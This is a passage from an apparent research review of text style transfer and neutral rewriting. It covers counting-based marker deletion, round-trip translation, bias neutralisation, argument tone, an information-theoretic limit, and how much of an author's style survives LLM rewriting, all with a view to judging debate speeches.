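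The method needs two collections of text, one per style. For every phrase of up to four words, the system compares how often it occurs in each collection. If the phrase *u* occurs *n*(*u*) times in the source style and *m*(*u*) times in the other, its salience is

*s*(*u*) = (*n*(*u*) + λ) / (*m*(*u*) + λ)

where λ, which Li and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero. A phrase whose salience exceeds a threshold counts as a marker of the source style. Their threshold for Yelp reviews was 15. A phrase that occurs 47 times in negative reviews and twice in positive ones has a salience of 48/3 = 16, so the system deletes it.

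The strongest version of the system then works as follows:

1. It deletes every marker from the input. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers" becomes "great food staff and very workers".
2. It searches the other collection for a sentence whose remaining words are similar and takes the markers from that sentence.
3. A neural network writes a new sentence from the remaining words and the new markers. For the restaurant example it produced "great food, awesome staff, very personable and very efficient atmosphere".

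The network learns the last step by rebuilding sentences from their own remaining words and markers. Li and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the markers during this training so that the network would learn to smooth the joins between the pieces, not just put them back together.

Human raters judged whether each output was grammatical, kept the right content and had the new attribute. The system succeeded on 29% of Yelp reviews, 29% of Amazon reviews and 43% of image captions that it had to make romantic or humorous. The best of three adversarially trained systems, two of them by Fu and colleagues, succeeded on 14%, 11% and 18%. Even a baseline that returned the most similar sentence from the other collection beat the adversarial systems on all three datasets, with 25%, 17% and 27%. People who rewrote the sentences by hand succeeded only 75%, 44% and 56% of the time.

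Deletion makes it easy to see both what was removed and where the system made mistakes. Li and colleagues compared their system's sentiment markers with people's edits to the same reviews and found that it had wrongly tagged "walked out" as sentiment. The phrase reports that the customer left, which may be the most important fact in a review. The system also treated "old" as neutral content, although a person had changed it to "new" to make the review positive.

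Both errors come from identifying style markers by counting phrases. A phrase can be more frequent in one style because people who write in that style tend to report a certain kind of event. For example, a list of markers built by comparing confident debate speeches with tentative ones would include "clearly", but also "probably", which the judge needs. If confident speakers also cite more measurements, the list might include "records" and "measured" too.

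The threshold leaves some evidence of style in the text. With the Yelp settings, a phrase that never occurs in the other collection must occur at least 15 times in its own to count as a marker. A phrase that occurs ten times, always in negative reviews, therefore stays in the text even though it identifies the style perfectly. Elazar and Goldberg's encoders similarly kept traces of rare words. Lowering the threshold would remove more of these rare phrases, but also more content.

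A 2019 successor, *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, formally defines the aim as splitting a sentence into a part with no style and a part with only style, which together are enough to rebuild the original. "Walked out" doesn't fit this split because it belongs in both parts. "Any competent engineer will tell you", from the earlier bridge example, has the same problem.

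*Stable Style Transformer* (2020) replaces the counting with a classifier. The system leaves out part of the sentence and treats that part as a marker if the classifier's estimate of the style changes by a large amount. Unlike counting, this method takes account of context, but the markers it finds depend on what the classifier has learned to rely on.

The words a style classifier relies on may well be content. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, tested style classifiers on parallel translations of the Bible, varying how much content the styles shared, from none of the same passages to all of them. Classifiers trained with little shared content got worse when content cues were no longer available, while those trained with much shared content held up better. A deletion system built on a classifier trained with little shared content would remove topic words as if they were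 style. Most ordinary collections, such as positive and negative reviews, are closer to the extreme where the styles share no passages.

### A bland version in between

The remaining approach, which researchers call normalise-then-stylise, first restates the input in generic wording and then adds the new style. The normalising step is the closest precursor to neutral rewriting. A well-known example is STRAP, from Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer's *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020). A paraphrasing model strips the input's style by restating it, and a smaller language model trained on one target style rewrites the paraphrase in that style.

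The two steps solve the problem of missing pairs. To train a system that writes like Shakespeare, the experimenter needs only Shakespeare's own lines. Paraphrasing them produces bland versions, and the system learns to turn each bland version back into the original. At test time, a modern sentence goes through the same paraphraser first, so the system always receives the kind of text it trained on, whatever style the user wrote in.

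In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) replace the paraphraser with round-trip translation, translating a text into another language and back. They argue that paraphrasers are trained on text with limited variety and do worse on styles they haven't seen. Translation models are trained on far more text, in this case about 241 million English–Chinese sentence pairs and 1.1 billion German–English pairs. These models are strongly biased towards common phrasing, so unusual wording tends to come back in a more common form.

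The system translates every sentence of a target-style collection through both Chinese and German, and pairs each bland result with its original. It then trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on these pairs. The target styles were expert medical writing, Shakespearean English, formal English and non-toxic English. A classifier for each style measured transfer strength, and BLEU compared each output with a human rewrite in the target style rather than with the source.

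To measure the effect of normalising, Liu and Koehn ran the same trained model on the raw test sentences and on round-tripped ones.

| Target style | Style accuracy, raw input | Style accuracy, round-tripped input | BLEU, raw input | BLEU, round-tripped input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical | 0.671 | 0.763 | 14.55 | 13.79 |
| Shakespearean | 0.731 | 0.842 | 18.69 | 17.35 |
| Formal | 0.556 | 0.612 | 26.62 | 24.17 |
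| Non-toxic | 0.902 | 0.912 | 20.21 | 19.91 |

Normalising made the output fit the target style better in all four cases, but it also lowered BLEU each time. The numbers come from single runs, and Liu and Koehn do not interpret accuracy differences below 0.02, so the gain for non-toxic English may not be real. They attribute the lower BLEU to some drift in meaning as the text passed through the other language. Part of the drop may be harmless, since BLEU gives no credit for synonyms.

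The gain in style accuracy is weaker evidence that the old style is gone. The model had trained only on round-tripped sentences, so it might have done better on them than on raw sentences because they were familiar, even if the round trip had removed little style. Nobody trained a classifier on the round-tripped sentences to see whether it could still recover the original style. Liu and Koehn say earlier work on round-trip translation assumes that the output keeps content but not style, and they don't test that assumption either.

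This gap does limited harm in style transfer because the second step rewrites the bland text in a new style. Neutral rewriting stops after the first step, so the judge sees any original style the round trip didn't remove.

Round-trip translation would probably also leave in much of what makes a debate speech persuasive. A good translator preserves everything a sentence conveys, including boasts and insults. "Any competent engineer will tell you" has an obvious German equivalent and would come back nearly intact. Hedges such as "probably" should survive for the same reason. The method works best at removing features of wording that translation does not preserve, such as archaic vocabulary or an author's favourite constructions.

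Translation can also render the same name or technical term differently in different places, so Liu and Koehn added a step that looks up preferred terms in a list and inserts them into the instructions. For Shakespeare this raised BLEU by 2.58 points, the largest gain from any single addition, but it slightly lowered both scores for formal English. In a debate, one side's "inspection log" might become "test report" and the other side's "maintenance record", and a judge might not notice that both sides are discussing the same document. A rewriter that sees the whole transcript at once would more easily keep such terms consistent.

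### Prompting a general model

A large language model can now rewrite a text in a given style when prompted, with no training data and no separate step to strip the original style. Liu and Koehn cite thirteen papers from 2022 to 2025 on this approach, but in their own tests a trained system did better than prompting. With five examples in the prompt, a Llama model reached a style accuracy of 0.396 for expert medical writing and 0.771 for Shakespeare. After training on the round-trip pairs, the same model reached 0.706 and 0.841 with no examples in the prompt.

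That comparison used a model with eight billion parameters, and much larger models may need the training less. The gap was widest for medical writing, which has a specialist vocabulary. General models are trained on more plain English than any other style, so special training helps a neutral rewriter less. Priest's rewriter for consumer complaints, for example, worked from written instructions.

Liu and Koehn also object to using a prompted model for the normalising step, because the bland text picks up the model's own habits and biases, which contaminates their training data. In a debate, these habits would do little harm if they were the same for both sides, since the judge could not use them to tell the speeches apart, but they would do harm if they varied with the tone of the original, as in the earlier example of "states" and "argues".

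## Which attributes can be changed without changing the claim

Whatever the method, some attributes are easier than others to change without changing the claim. Rewriting can make a sentence formal without asserting anything new, but turning a complaint into praise changes what the sentence asserts. Researchers have tested rewriting on four attributes that cover most of the range between these cases: formality, slanted wording, the tone of arguments, and sentiment. The table lists them in order, starting with the one that is least part of the message. The formality and argument examples are invented.

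| Attribute | Before | After | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | "idk if the pump still works" | "I do not know whether the pump still works." | Almost nothing |
| Slanted wording | "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" | "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician" | Whether the writer vouches for the charge |
| Argument tone | "Only a fool would ban it. It saves lives!" | "I would not ban it, because it saves lives." | The insult, and perhaps the strength of the view |
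| Sentiment | "The food was great." | "The food was awful." | The opinion itself |

Human ratings partly support this order. Pauli and colleagues found that the correlation between style change and content preservation was positive for formality, negative for sentiment, and in between, at +0.10, for rewritten arguments. They suggest that good rewrites tend to succeed at everything, which raises the correlation, while large style changes damage content, which lowers it. The damage seems to matter most for sentiment. But different systems produced the rewrites in each dataset, and none of the datasets covers slanted wording.

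### Formality

The standard test set for formality is GYAFC, released by Rao and Tetreault in 2018, which pairs informal sentences with formal versions that people wrote. Liu and Koehn tested their round-trip translation system on 2,748 of these pairs. At the system's best setting, their classifier labelled 64.4% of the outputs as formal, and the outputs had a BLEU score of 24.3 against the human versions. Prompting the same base model with five examples gave 52.1% formal outputs and a BLEU score of 19.3. The unchanged informal sentences scored 14.9% and 16.5 on the same measures.

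The system improved on both scores at once, which would be surprising if formality were part of the message. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because any wording that matches the human's formal version raises the BLEU score, including the formal words themselves. The 64.4% is also a little low as a measure of the system because, as Liu and Koehn point out, their formality classifier has a harder task than their classifier for Shakespearean English, which labelled only 0.9% of unchanged modern sentences as Shakespearean.

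Changing formality can still change certainty, because many informal phrases are hedges. Rewriting "the pump's kinda broken" as "The pump is broken" makes the sentence more formal and the claim stronger. The formality classifier would score the rewrite as more formal, and losing one word would barely change the BLEU score.

### Slanted wording

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors, among other things, not to state opinions as facts. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected 181,496 pairs of sentences from before and after edits that editors had justified by this policy. They labelled 500 of the pairs by hand and found three kinds of slant:

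- Framing (57.7%), where a loaded word takes a side. One editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game.
- Epistemological bias (25.0%), where the wording makes a claim more or less believable. One editor changed "exposé" to "statements" in a sentence about nutrition studies.
- Demographic assumptions (11.7%), such as writing "his career" about programmers in general.

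Pryzant and colleagues classed 5.6% of the edits as noise. Of the other types, framing edits are the closest to pure style, though calling something "pilfered" also accuses someone of copying without permission. Epistemological edits change a claim's certainty, which is part of its content. "Exposed" presupposes that McCain is unprincipled, while "described" leaves the question open. "Described" is fairer if the charge is disputed, but if the evidence has already established the charge, "described" hides that fact. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that a better system would know when a presupposition is true. In a debate, a rewriter with that knowledge would settle the question before the judge saw it.

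Pryzant and colleagues trained two systems on edits that changed a single word. One has a separate detector that estimates which words are biased and passes its estimates to an editing network. The other uses a single network. Raters scored how much each rewrite changed the original's bias, from −2 to 2, and its meaning, from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Source of the rewrite | Change in bias | Change in meaning | Matches the editor's version exactly |
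|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | −0.47 | 1.00 | 45.8% |
| Single network | −0.42 | 0.76 | 44.9% |
| Wikipedia editors | −0.55 | 1.13 | 100% |

In bias neutralisation, the rewrites that removed more bias also changed more meaning, even when they were made by the experienced humans whose edits the systems were copying. The meaning scores are rough because the raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33). The exact-match rate is too harsh a test because it counts some successful rewrites as errors. Of 50 errors that the researchers examined, 42% were edits that differed from the editor's, and four-fifths of those still neutralised the sentence.

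The systems did less well outside Wikipedia. On sentences from Donald Trump's campaign speeches, the single network's reduction in bias was not statistically significant, though raters still noticed changes in meaning. In a sentence from a collection of partisan books and magazines, both systems replaced "Activists" with "critics" in "Activists have filed a lawsuit". The two words may refer to the same people, but they describe them differently.

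Large language models make much bigger edits. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to neutralize 200 biased sentences from the same collection, using four different prompts. On average it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Ignoring common words like "the", GPT-4 made 13.9 word changes per sentence, while the editors made 3.8. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, an instruction to edit only what was necessary raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it caught from 77% to 67%.

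Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 people an original text with two unlabeled rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. The readers picked GPT-4's more heavily edited version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also thought that 41% of GPT-4's rewrites under the simpler method, and 40% of the editors' rewrites, had removed information beyond what neutrality required. Those rates are high for such short texts, although about a third of readers typically disagreed with the majority on this question.

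Better models might not solve the problem, as one of the sentences shows. The original said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" under one method and "provides services" under the other. Someone could defend each rewrite as neutral, but the three make different claims about whether the medicine works.

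In a separate test, three language models averaged 58% accuracy at judging whether a sentence was biased, where guessing would give 50%. Some models flagged a sentence as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", when it was reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A rewriter that made the same mistake would damage a debate speech that quotes an opponent's insult to object to it.

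### The tone of arguments

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used texts much closer to a debate speech. Their corpus has 2,191 arguments from reviews, discussion forums and question-and-answer sites. Annotators had marked 1,182 as inappropriate, for flaws ranging from toxic emotions to being hard to understand. In one example from a debate on abortion, the writer shows little interest in anyone else's opinion and is so emotional that the point is hard to follow. The rewrite tones down the emotion and adds a more open ending.

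An open ending changes the argument, because it makes the writer sound less certain. Ziegenbein and colleagues accept this, pointing out that the fault sometimes lies in the content itself. Their task therefore lets the rewriter add and delete content, which most style transfer tasks forbid.

They started from a language model that they had only prompted to rewrite arguments, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward for a rewrite *y* of an argument *x* was

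*r* = α · similarity(*x*, *y*) + (1 − α) · appropriateness(*y*)

where α sets how much similarity counts. One automatic score measured similarity to the original and a classifier measured appropriateness. By changing the weights, the researchers produced four versions of the model. They also paid five native English speakers to rewrite the 225 test arguments, and asked other native speakers to rate the rewrites from 1 to 5.

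| Rewriter | Classifier accepts as appropriate | Automatic similarity | Raters: appropriate | Raters: keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for appropriateness only | 96.0% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 |
| Trained mainly for appropriateness | 93.3% | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| Trained for both equally | 82.7% | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 |
| Trained mainly for similarity | 37.3% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 |
| Prompted only | 62.1% | 0.62 | 3.22 | 4.17 |
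| People | 77.3% | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The four trained versions trade meaning preservation against appropriateness, on both the automatic scores and the human ratings. Raters thought the human rewrites kept more meaning and were more appropriate than the equally weighted model's, although the human rewrites had a lower automatic similarity score. The prompted model also beat the equally weighted one on both human ratings. Some of the trade-off in the table therefore comes from the training method and the scores it used, and a better rewriter might avoid it.

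Raters also ranked the six rewrites of each argument. The model trained for appropriateness alone came first 44.9% of the time, with an average rank of 1.89, ahead of the human rewrites at 3.18. But that model preserved the least meaning, and in rare cases its rewrites reversed or neutralised the writer's position. As with Wikipedia sentences, readers' preference for a rewrite is poor evidence that it preserves the original argument.

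Removing only the insults is easier. Liu and Koehn also tested their system on toxic sentences that people had rewritten to be non-toxic. At the best setting, their classifier classified 93.5% of the outputs as non-toxic. The BLEU score was 17.9, compared with 20.0 for copying the input, which already shares most of its words with the clean version. But an inoffensive argument can still be slanted or overconfident, so removing toxicity removes only part of the presentation.

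Persuasive language covers more of what a debater would use. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, define it as a style of writing that uses rhetorical devices to influence the reader. They distinguish it from convincing someone with evidence and logic, and the debate proposal relies on the same distinction. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* makes a similar assumption.

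A 2024 paper introduces "transsuasion", the task of making an unpersuasive text persuasive while keeping its meaning, and supplies 1.57 million example pairs from social media.

To measure persuasive language, Pauli and colleagues had language models rewrite short texts from news, advertising-style headlines, online arguments, donation appeals and US presidential debates. Half of the 2,697 rewrites were meant to be more persuasive and half less. Three people compared each rewrite with its original, choosing the more persuasive text and rating the difference from 1 (marginal) to 3 (heavy). When the models were told to tone a text down, annotators nearly always agreed that the rewrite was less persuasive. Instructions to make a text more persuasive worked less reliably, and on online arguments the annotators' choices did not match the instruction at all.

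Even a plain request to paraphrase made texts less persuasive. For Llama 3, annotators put the average drop at 1.13, a little more than marginal, even though the researchers had picked source texts that already showed signs of persuasion. The effect also depends on the role the prompt gives the model. When Llama 3 had the role of a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases tended to be more persuasive than the originals. Politician roles had a similar effect, which grew as the politician became more extreme. A developer who wants a neutral rewriter therefore has to check the whole prompt, including any role it gives the model.

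Pauli and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites invented or omitted facts, so the arguments may or may not have stayed intact when persuasive language fell by 1.13.

### Sentiment

Sentiment is the extreme case of an attribute that can't be changed without changing the claim. When a Yelp review calls the food great, that opinion is the claim, so reversing the sentiment keeps only the topic.

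Graders also have trouble deciding what a sentiment rewrite should preserve. In the 2025 study of content scores, Pauli and colleagues compared Llama 3's content ratings with human ones. The correlation was 0.84 for formality but only 0.36 for Yelp reviews, which may be because people and the model separated opinion from content differently. However, the correlation was 0.80 on the 50 sentiment examples in the researchers' own test set.

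A neutral rewriter would keep or drop the opinion in a review, not reverse it. Rewriting a positive review as "The customer commented on the food" removes both the sentiment and the claim. "The customer liked the food" keeps the claim, but a probe would easily detect the sentiment.

### Where a debater's devices fall

None of these experiments tested debate speeches, but they give a rough idea of which rhetorical devices a rewriter could remove without changing the claim. The devices in the table are ranked from those that seem least part of the message to those that seem most part of it, except for ordering, which has no fixed place.

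| Device | Nearest tested attribute | What a plain rewrite might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Formality | Which point the debater thinks matters most |
| Jargon | Formality | Precision |
| Emotive wording | Slanted wording, argument tone | An accusation inside a loaded word |
| Appeals to authority | Epistemological bias | Evidence |
| Ordering | None | The steps of the reasoning |

Capital letters and exclamation marks are easy to remove. Repetition is nearly as easy, as long as the rewriter keeps one copy of the point. But "clearly" and "without doubt" express certainty as well as emphasis, so they belong with the hedges.

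Jargon is safe to replace only where a plain word has the same meaning. In engineering, "fatigue" means cracking under repeated load, so changing it to "wear" would change the stated cause of the bridge collapse in the earlier example. Liu and Koehn's medical test doesn't establish how often replacing jargon changes the meaning, because it covered rewriting from lay wording to expert wording.

Removing an emotive word can change the claim if the word also makes an accusation. One of Pryzant and colleagues' systems deleted "amazing" from "This includes amazing Americans", which loses little. When the researchers directed the same system to change "assassination", it wrote "killing", which drops the suggestion that the killing was deliberate and political.

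Appeals to authority are further along the scale. A named expert with a relevant finding is evidence, so the rewriter should keep both the name and the finding. "Everyone knows" is almost no evidence. "Any competent engineer will tell you", from the bridge example, is between the two.

The research gives little evidence on whether points can be reordered without changing the claim, because most of the datasets consist of single sentences. Ziegenbein and colleagues rewrote whole arguments but did not score the order of the points. Moving a strong point to the front may change only how it strikes the reader, but in a chain of reasoning or an account of events, the order is part of the claim.

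### A limit on style-free rewriting

Information theory can show why attributes that overlap with the message are hard to remove. Let *S* be the style of the original, *C* its content and *Z* the rewrite. The entropy *H*(*C*) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the content before reading anything. It is 1 bit for a yes/no question with equally likely answers. *H*(*C*|*S*) is the uncertainty that remains after they learn the style. The mutual information *I*(*C*;*S*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C*|*S*) measures how much the style reveals about the content.

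Suppose the rewrite carries no information about the style, so that *I*(*Z*;*S*) = 0. Then:

1. *I*(*Z*;*C*) ≤ *I*(*Z*;*C*,*S*), because the rewrite can't tell a reader less about content and style together than about content alone.
2. *I*(*Z*;*C*,*S*) = *I*(*Z*;*S*) + *I*(*Z*;*C*|*S*), by the chain rule for mutual information. The first term on the right is zero.
3. *I*(*Z*;*C*|*S*) ≤ *H*(*C*|*S*), because the rewrite can't remove more uncertainty than there is.

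Together these steps give

*I*(*Z*;*C*) ≤ *H*(*C*|*S*) = *H*(*C*) − *I*(*C*;*S*)

The more the style reveals about the content, the less content a style-free rewrite can carry.

As an example, take 1,000 debate speeches, half confident and half tentative. Let the content be a single yes/no fact, whether the speech cites a measurement. Suppose that 400 of the confident speeches cite one and only 100 of the tentative speeches do, so that tone and content agree 80% of the time. The uncertainty left after learning the tone is

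*H*(*C*|*S*) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Tone and content share about 0.28 bits of information, so a perfectly style-free rewrite can keep at most about 0.72 of the 1 bit of content.

In this example, the rewriter can't convey even 0.72 bits per speech. To hide the tone, it has to produce the same mix of outputs for confident and tentative speeches. Only 100 confident speeches lack a measurement, so it can truthfully output "no measurement" for at most 100 speeches in each group. Only 100 tentative speeches have one, so the same limit applies to "measurement". The rewriter must leave the other 300 speeches in each group vague. The reader learns whether there is a measurement for 400 of the 1,000 speeches and nothing about it for the rest, an average of 0.4 bits per speech.

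A sensible rewriter would keep every measurement, and a probe could then guess the original tone with 80% accuracy from the measurements alone. So the debate proposal should require *I*(*Z*;*S*|*C*) = 0 rather than *I*(*Z*;*S*) = 0, meaning that the rewrite (*Z*) reveals nothing about the style (*S*) beyond what the content (*C*) already reveals. A rewrite that lists exactly the claims and evidence meets this condition and loses no content. Experimenters can test for it with the paired speeches described earlier, which share a content plan and differ in tone.

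The bound also depends on the collection of texts. In a collection of paired speeches, style and content are independent, so *I*(*C*;*S*) is zero and the bound allows the rewrite to carry all the content. A strong correlation may reflect only how someone gathered the texts. In Kirichenko's Russian corpus, the human and machine texts came from different sources, so knowing a document's source was typically enough to separate them perfectly.

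The bound also doesn't measure importance, since it counts bits, and the missing ones could be trivial or could decide the debate. But for sentiment, collecting the texts differently would not help. Suppose *S* is whether a review is positive and *C* is whether the customer liked the food. In sincere reviews of the food the two always agree, so *H*(*C*|*S*) is zero and a rewrite without sentiment can't convey the opinion.

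## How much of a writer's style survives a language model's rewrite

Researchers seldom have pairs of texts that differ only in tone, so studies of prompted rewriting mostly use the writer's identity as a label, because it is easier to get. They train a classifier on writing by a group of known people, then test whether it can identify the author of a new text. If it still can after a language model has rewritten the text, the rewrite has kept something that identifies the writer.

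Researchers don't have to define style beforehand if they use the author's name as the label. But authors also write about different topics, so a classifier can recognise an author by topic, which a rewriter is supposed to keep.

### The erasure rate

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured what AI writing assistants do to a person's idiolect, meaning their own habits of language. Their Idiolect Erasure Rate is the drop in a classifier's accuracy at naming authors:

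erasure rate = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the rewritten texts

If the classifier names the right author for 80% of the originals and 30% of the rewrites, the erasure rate is 50 percentage points.

Malik and Awan used 200 posts by 50 bloggers, 80 emails by 20 Enron employees, and 100 Reuters news articles by 25 journalists, all written before today's language models existed. They instructed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to rewrite the texts heavily to make them clearer and more professional.

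Two classifiers then predicted each text's author. One counts short sequences of characters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network built to recognise authors. It turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the person whose earlier writing has the most similar average list. Shuffling the words cut LUAR's accuracy from 71.0% to 20.5%, so it relies on more than vocabulary.

| Texts | Accuracy from guessing | Character and word counts, original | Character and word counts, rewritten | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten |
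|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2% | 81.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Email | 5% | 93.8% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News | 4% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

For LUAR, the erasure rate was 66.5 points on blogs, 52.5 on email and 1.0 on news, and the news figure was not statistically significant. Each journalist covered a fixed beat, so the topic still identified the author after the rewrite. A classifier that used only function words, such as "the" and "of", lost a lot of accuracy on the same articles, which shows that the rewrite did change the journalists' style.

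The two classifiers did equally well on blogs before the rewrite, but afterwards the simpler one was right almost three times as often as the other. Malik and Awan therefore treat the erasure rate as depending on the rewriter, the classifier and the texts together. For the debate proposal, the most accurate classifier matters most, because a judge or debater can use any clue that works. On these blogs, the best accuracy after the rewrite is at least 42.5%, about 21 times the rate from guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from names and subject words, which a good rewriter keeps.

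Both classifiers were also trained only on original texts, so their accuracy on the rewrites is a lower bound on what someone could recover about the author.

The size of the rewriting model made little difference. Against LUAR, GPT-4o-mini had an erasure rate of 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on email, and Gemini Flash had 60.5 and 52.5. Some clues in the emails were obvious, such as sign-off names and quoted text. Removing these lowered LUAR's accuracy on the originals from 71% to 58%, but rewriting still lowered it by another 39 points.

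How much of a writer's style survives a rewrite varies widely between writers. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models prompted to hide the author's identity while keeping the meaning. The average detection score fell from 0.94 to 0.50 when LLaMA paraphrased the texts and to 0.63 when GPT-4 did. The score dropped sharply for some IMDb and Yelp reviewers but barely moved for others. If debaters' habits vary as much in how well they survive rewriting, training would favour the ones that survive, even if most do not.

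### How much the instruction matters

Correcting a text removes much less of the author's style than rewriting it. When Malik and Awan told the model to fix only grammar and spelling, the classifier that counts characters and words lost 5.0 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, a drop that was not significant for email. LUAR lost 15 points after correction by a grammar program that does not generate new text, compared with 66.5 after the heavy rewrite. Telling the model to preserve the author's voice helped the character and word classifier, but the rewrite still removed most of what LUAR relied on.

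Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found similar limits with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, each under three prompts. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story and preserve its meaning, the second only to rewrite it, and the third to improve it and preserve the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, such as sentence length and the share of function words.

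Under the improvement prompt, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Van Nuenen summarised the changes with Cohen's *d*, which divides the change in an average by the spread of the values. A *d* of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The mean *d* was 1.11 for the improvement prompt, 1.16 for the plain rewrite and 0.76 for the voice-preserving one.

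Dropping the word "improve" made almost no difference, and asking for the author's voice reduced the change by only about a third. This is mildly encouraging for building a neutral rewriter, since the models flatten personal style even when not asked to. It also suggests that the models have a strong default style, which may not be the plain style the proposal needs.

Asking for a neutral style may not add much either. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, used neutral rewriting as a step in identifying authors. Their method works as follows:

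1. A language model restates both the disputed text and a text by a candidate author in a neutral style.
2. Another model sees the candidate's text next to its neutral version, as an example of how that person writes.
3. It then receives the neutral version of the disputed text, and the method calculates how probable the disputed text's actual wording is.
4. The candidate whose example makes that wording most probable is the predicted author.

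With an eight-billion-parameter model, the method identified the right author for between 70% and 89% of texts in three sets of fiction, but only 21% in a noisy set of corporate emails. The results did not differ significantly when Miralles-González and colleagues replaced the instruction to rewrite in a neutral style with a plain request to paraphrase. They say it is debatable whether a neutral style exists, and claim only that the neutral-style prompt is useful.

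The method's success on fiction suggests that the neutral versions lost some of the author's style. If they had kept all of it, the example of the candidate's writing would have added little. The experiment does not measure how much style the neutral versions kept.

### A shift in style can look like erasure

A fixed probe can fail because the rewriter has moved every text in the same direction, even if the differences between writers are intact. Suppose Ann uses 2 commas per 100 words and Ben uses 6. A fixed probe trained on their originals might attribute anything under 4 to Ann and anything over 4 to Ben. If the rewriter adds 5 commas per 100 words to every text, Ann's texts will have 7 and Ben's 11. The probe will attribute all of them to Ben, and with equal numbers of texts from each writer it will be right half the time, no better than guessing. A probe retrained on the rewrites would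 move the dividing line to 9 and be right every time.

Van Nuenen's results may include some of this effect. He tested whether the rewrites still resembled their sources by comparing each one with all 300 originals on character patterns and word length, then checking whether the closest original was its source. It was for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. But Claude's rewrites were only 9% less spread out than the originals on a larger set of 58 features. They seem to have moved far from the originals without becoming nearly identical to each other. The remaining spread could be new variation that Claude added or old differences between writers, and the matching test can't distinguish them.

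The same problem shows up in Utami and Sasano's *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), where L1 means a writer's native language. They trained two classifiers on 1,600 scientific abstracts to recognise eight groups of writers: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They inferred the labels from authors' names and affiliations. The test set had 1,200 abstracts from three periods, which GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B rewrote under prompts ranging from light proofreading to full fluency improvement. Utami and Sasano averaged the results over the prompts and never used a model to classify its own rewrites.

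The table gives the reported F1 scores for abstracts from 2015 or earlier. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Rewriter | F1 before rewriting | F1 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.462 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.569 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GPT-4o | 0.715 | 0.528 |

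Even the lowest score is well above the roughly 0.125 expected from guessing among eight equal groups. The rewriters removed some of the native-language signal from abstracts that were already fluent and mostly peer-reviewed.

After GPT-4o's rewrites, the Qwen classifier recognised 11% of the British abstracts, down from 56%, but its recognition of American abstracts rose from 70% to 77% and of Korean abstracts stayed at about 76%. The labels "American" and "Korean" also became much less reliable. The averages imply that the classifier called about 114 of the 400 abstracts American, up from 58, and about 86 Korean, up from 47.

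Half of the rewritten abstracts ended up in two of the eight groups, as would happen if rewriting shifted them all in the same direction. The drift towards American English is plausible given the models' training data. The Korean result is odder, though Utami and Sasano had duplicated some of the older Korean abstracts to fill that group. A retrained probe could learn where each group's abstracts had moved, but it could not recover differences that the rewriter had removed.

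The distinction also matters when pooling several texts by one person. With 20 bloggers, Malik and Awan identified every author once LUAR had eight original posts from each. With rewritten posts, accuracy levelled off near 50%, and they conclude that more messages do not bring the lost identity back. But that is still about ten times the 5% expected from guessing. Averaging over many posts cancels only random errors. If the rewriter consistently makes Ann's posts look like Ben's, more posts will make a fixed probe more confident in the wrong answer. A probe retrained on rewritten posts might learn that pattern.

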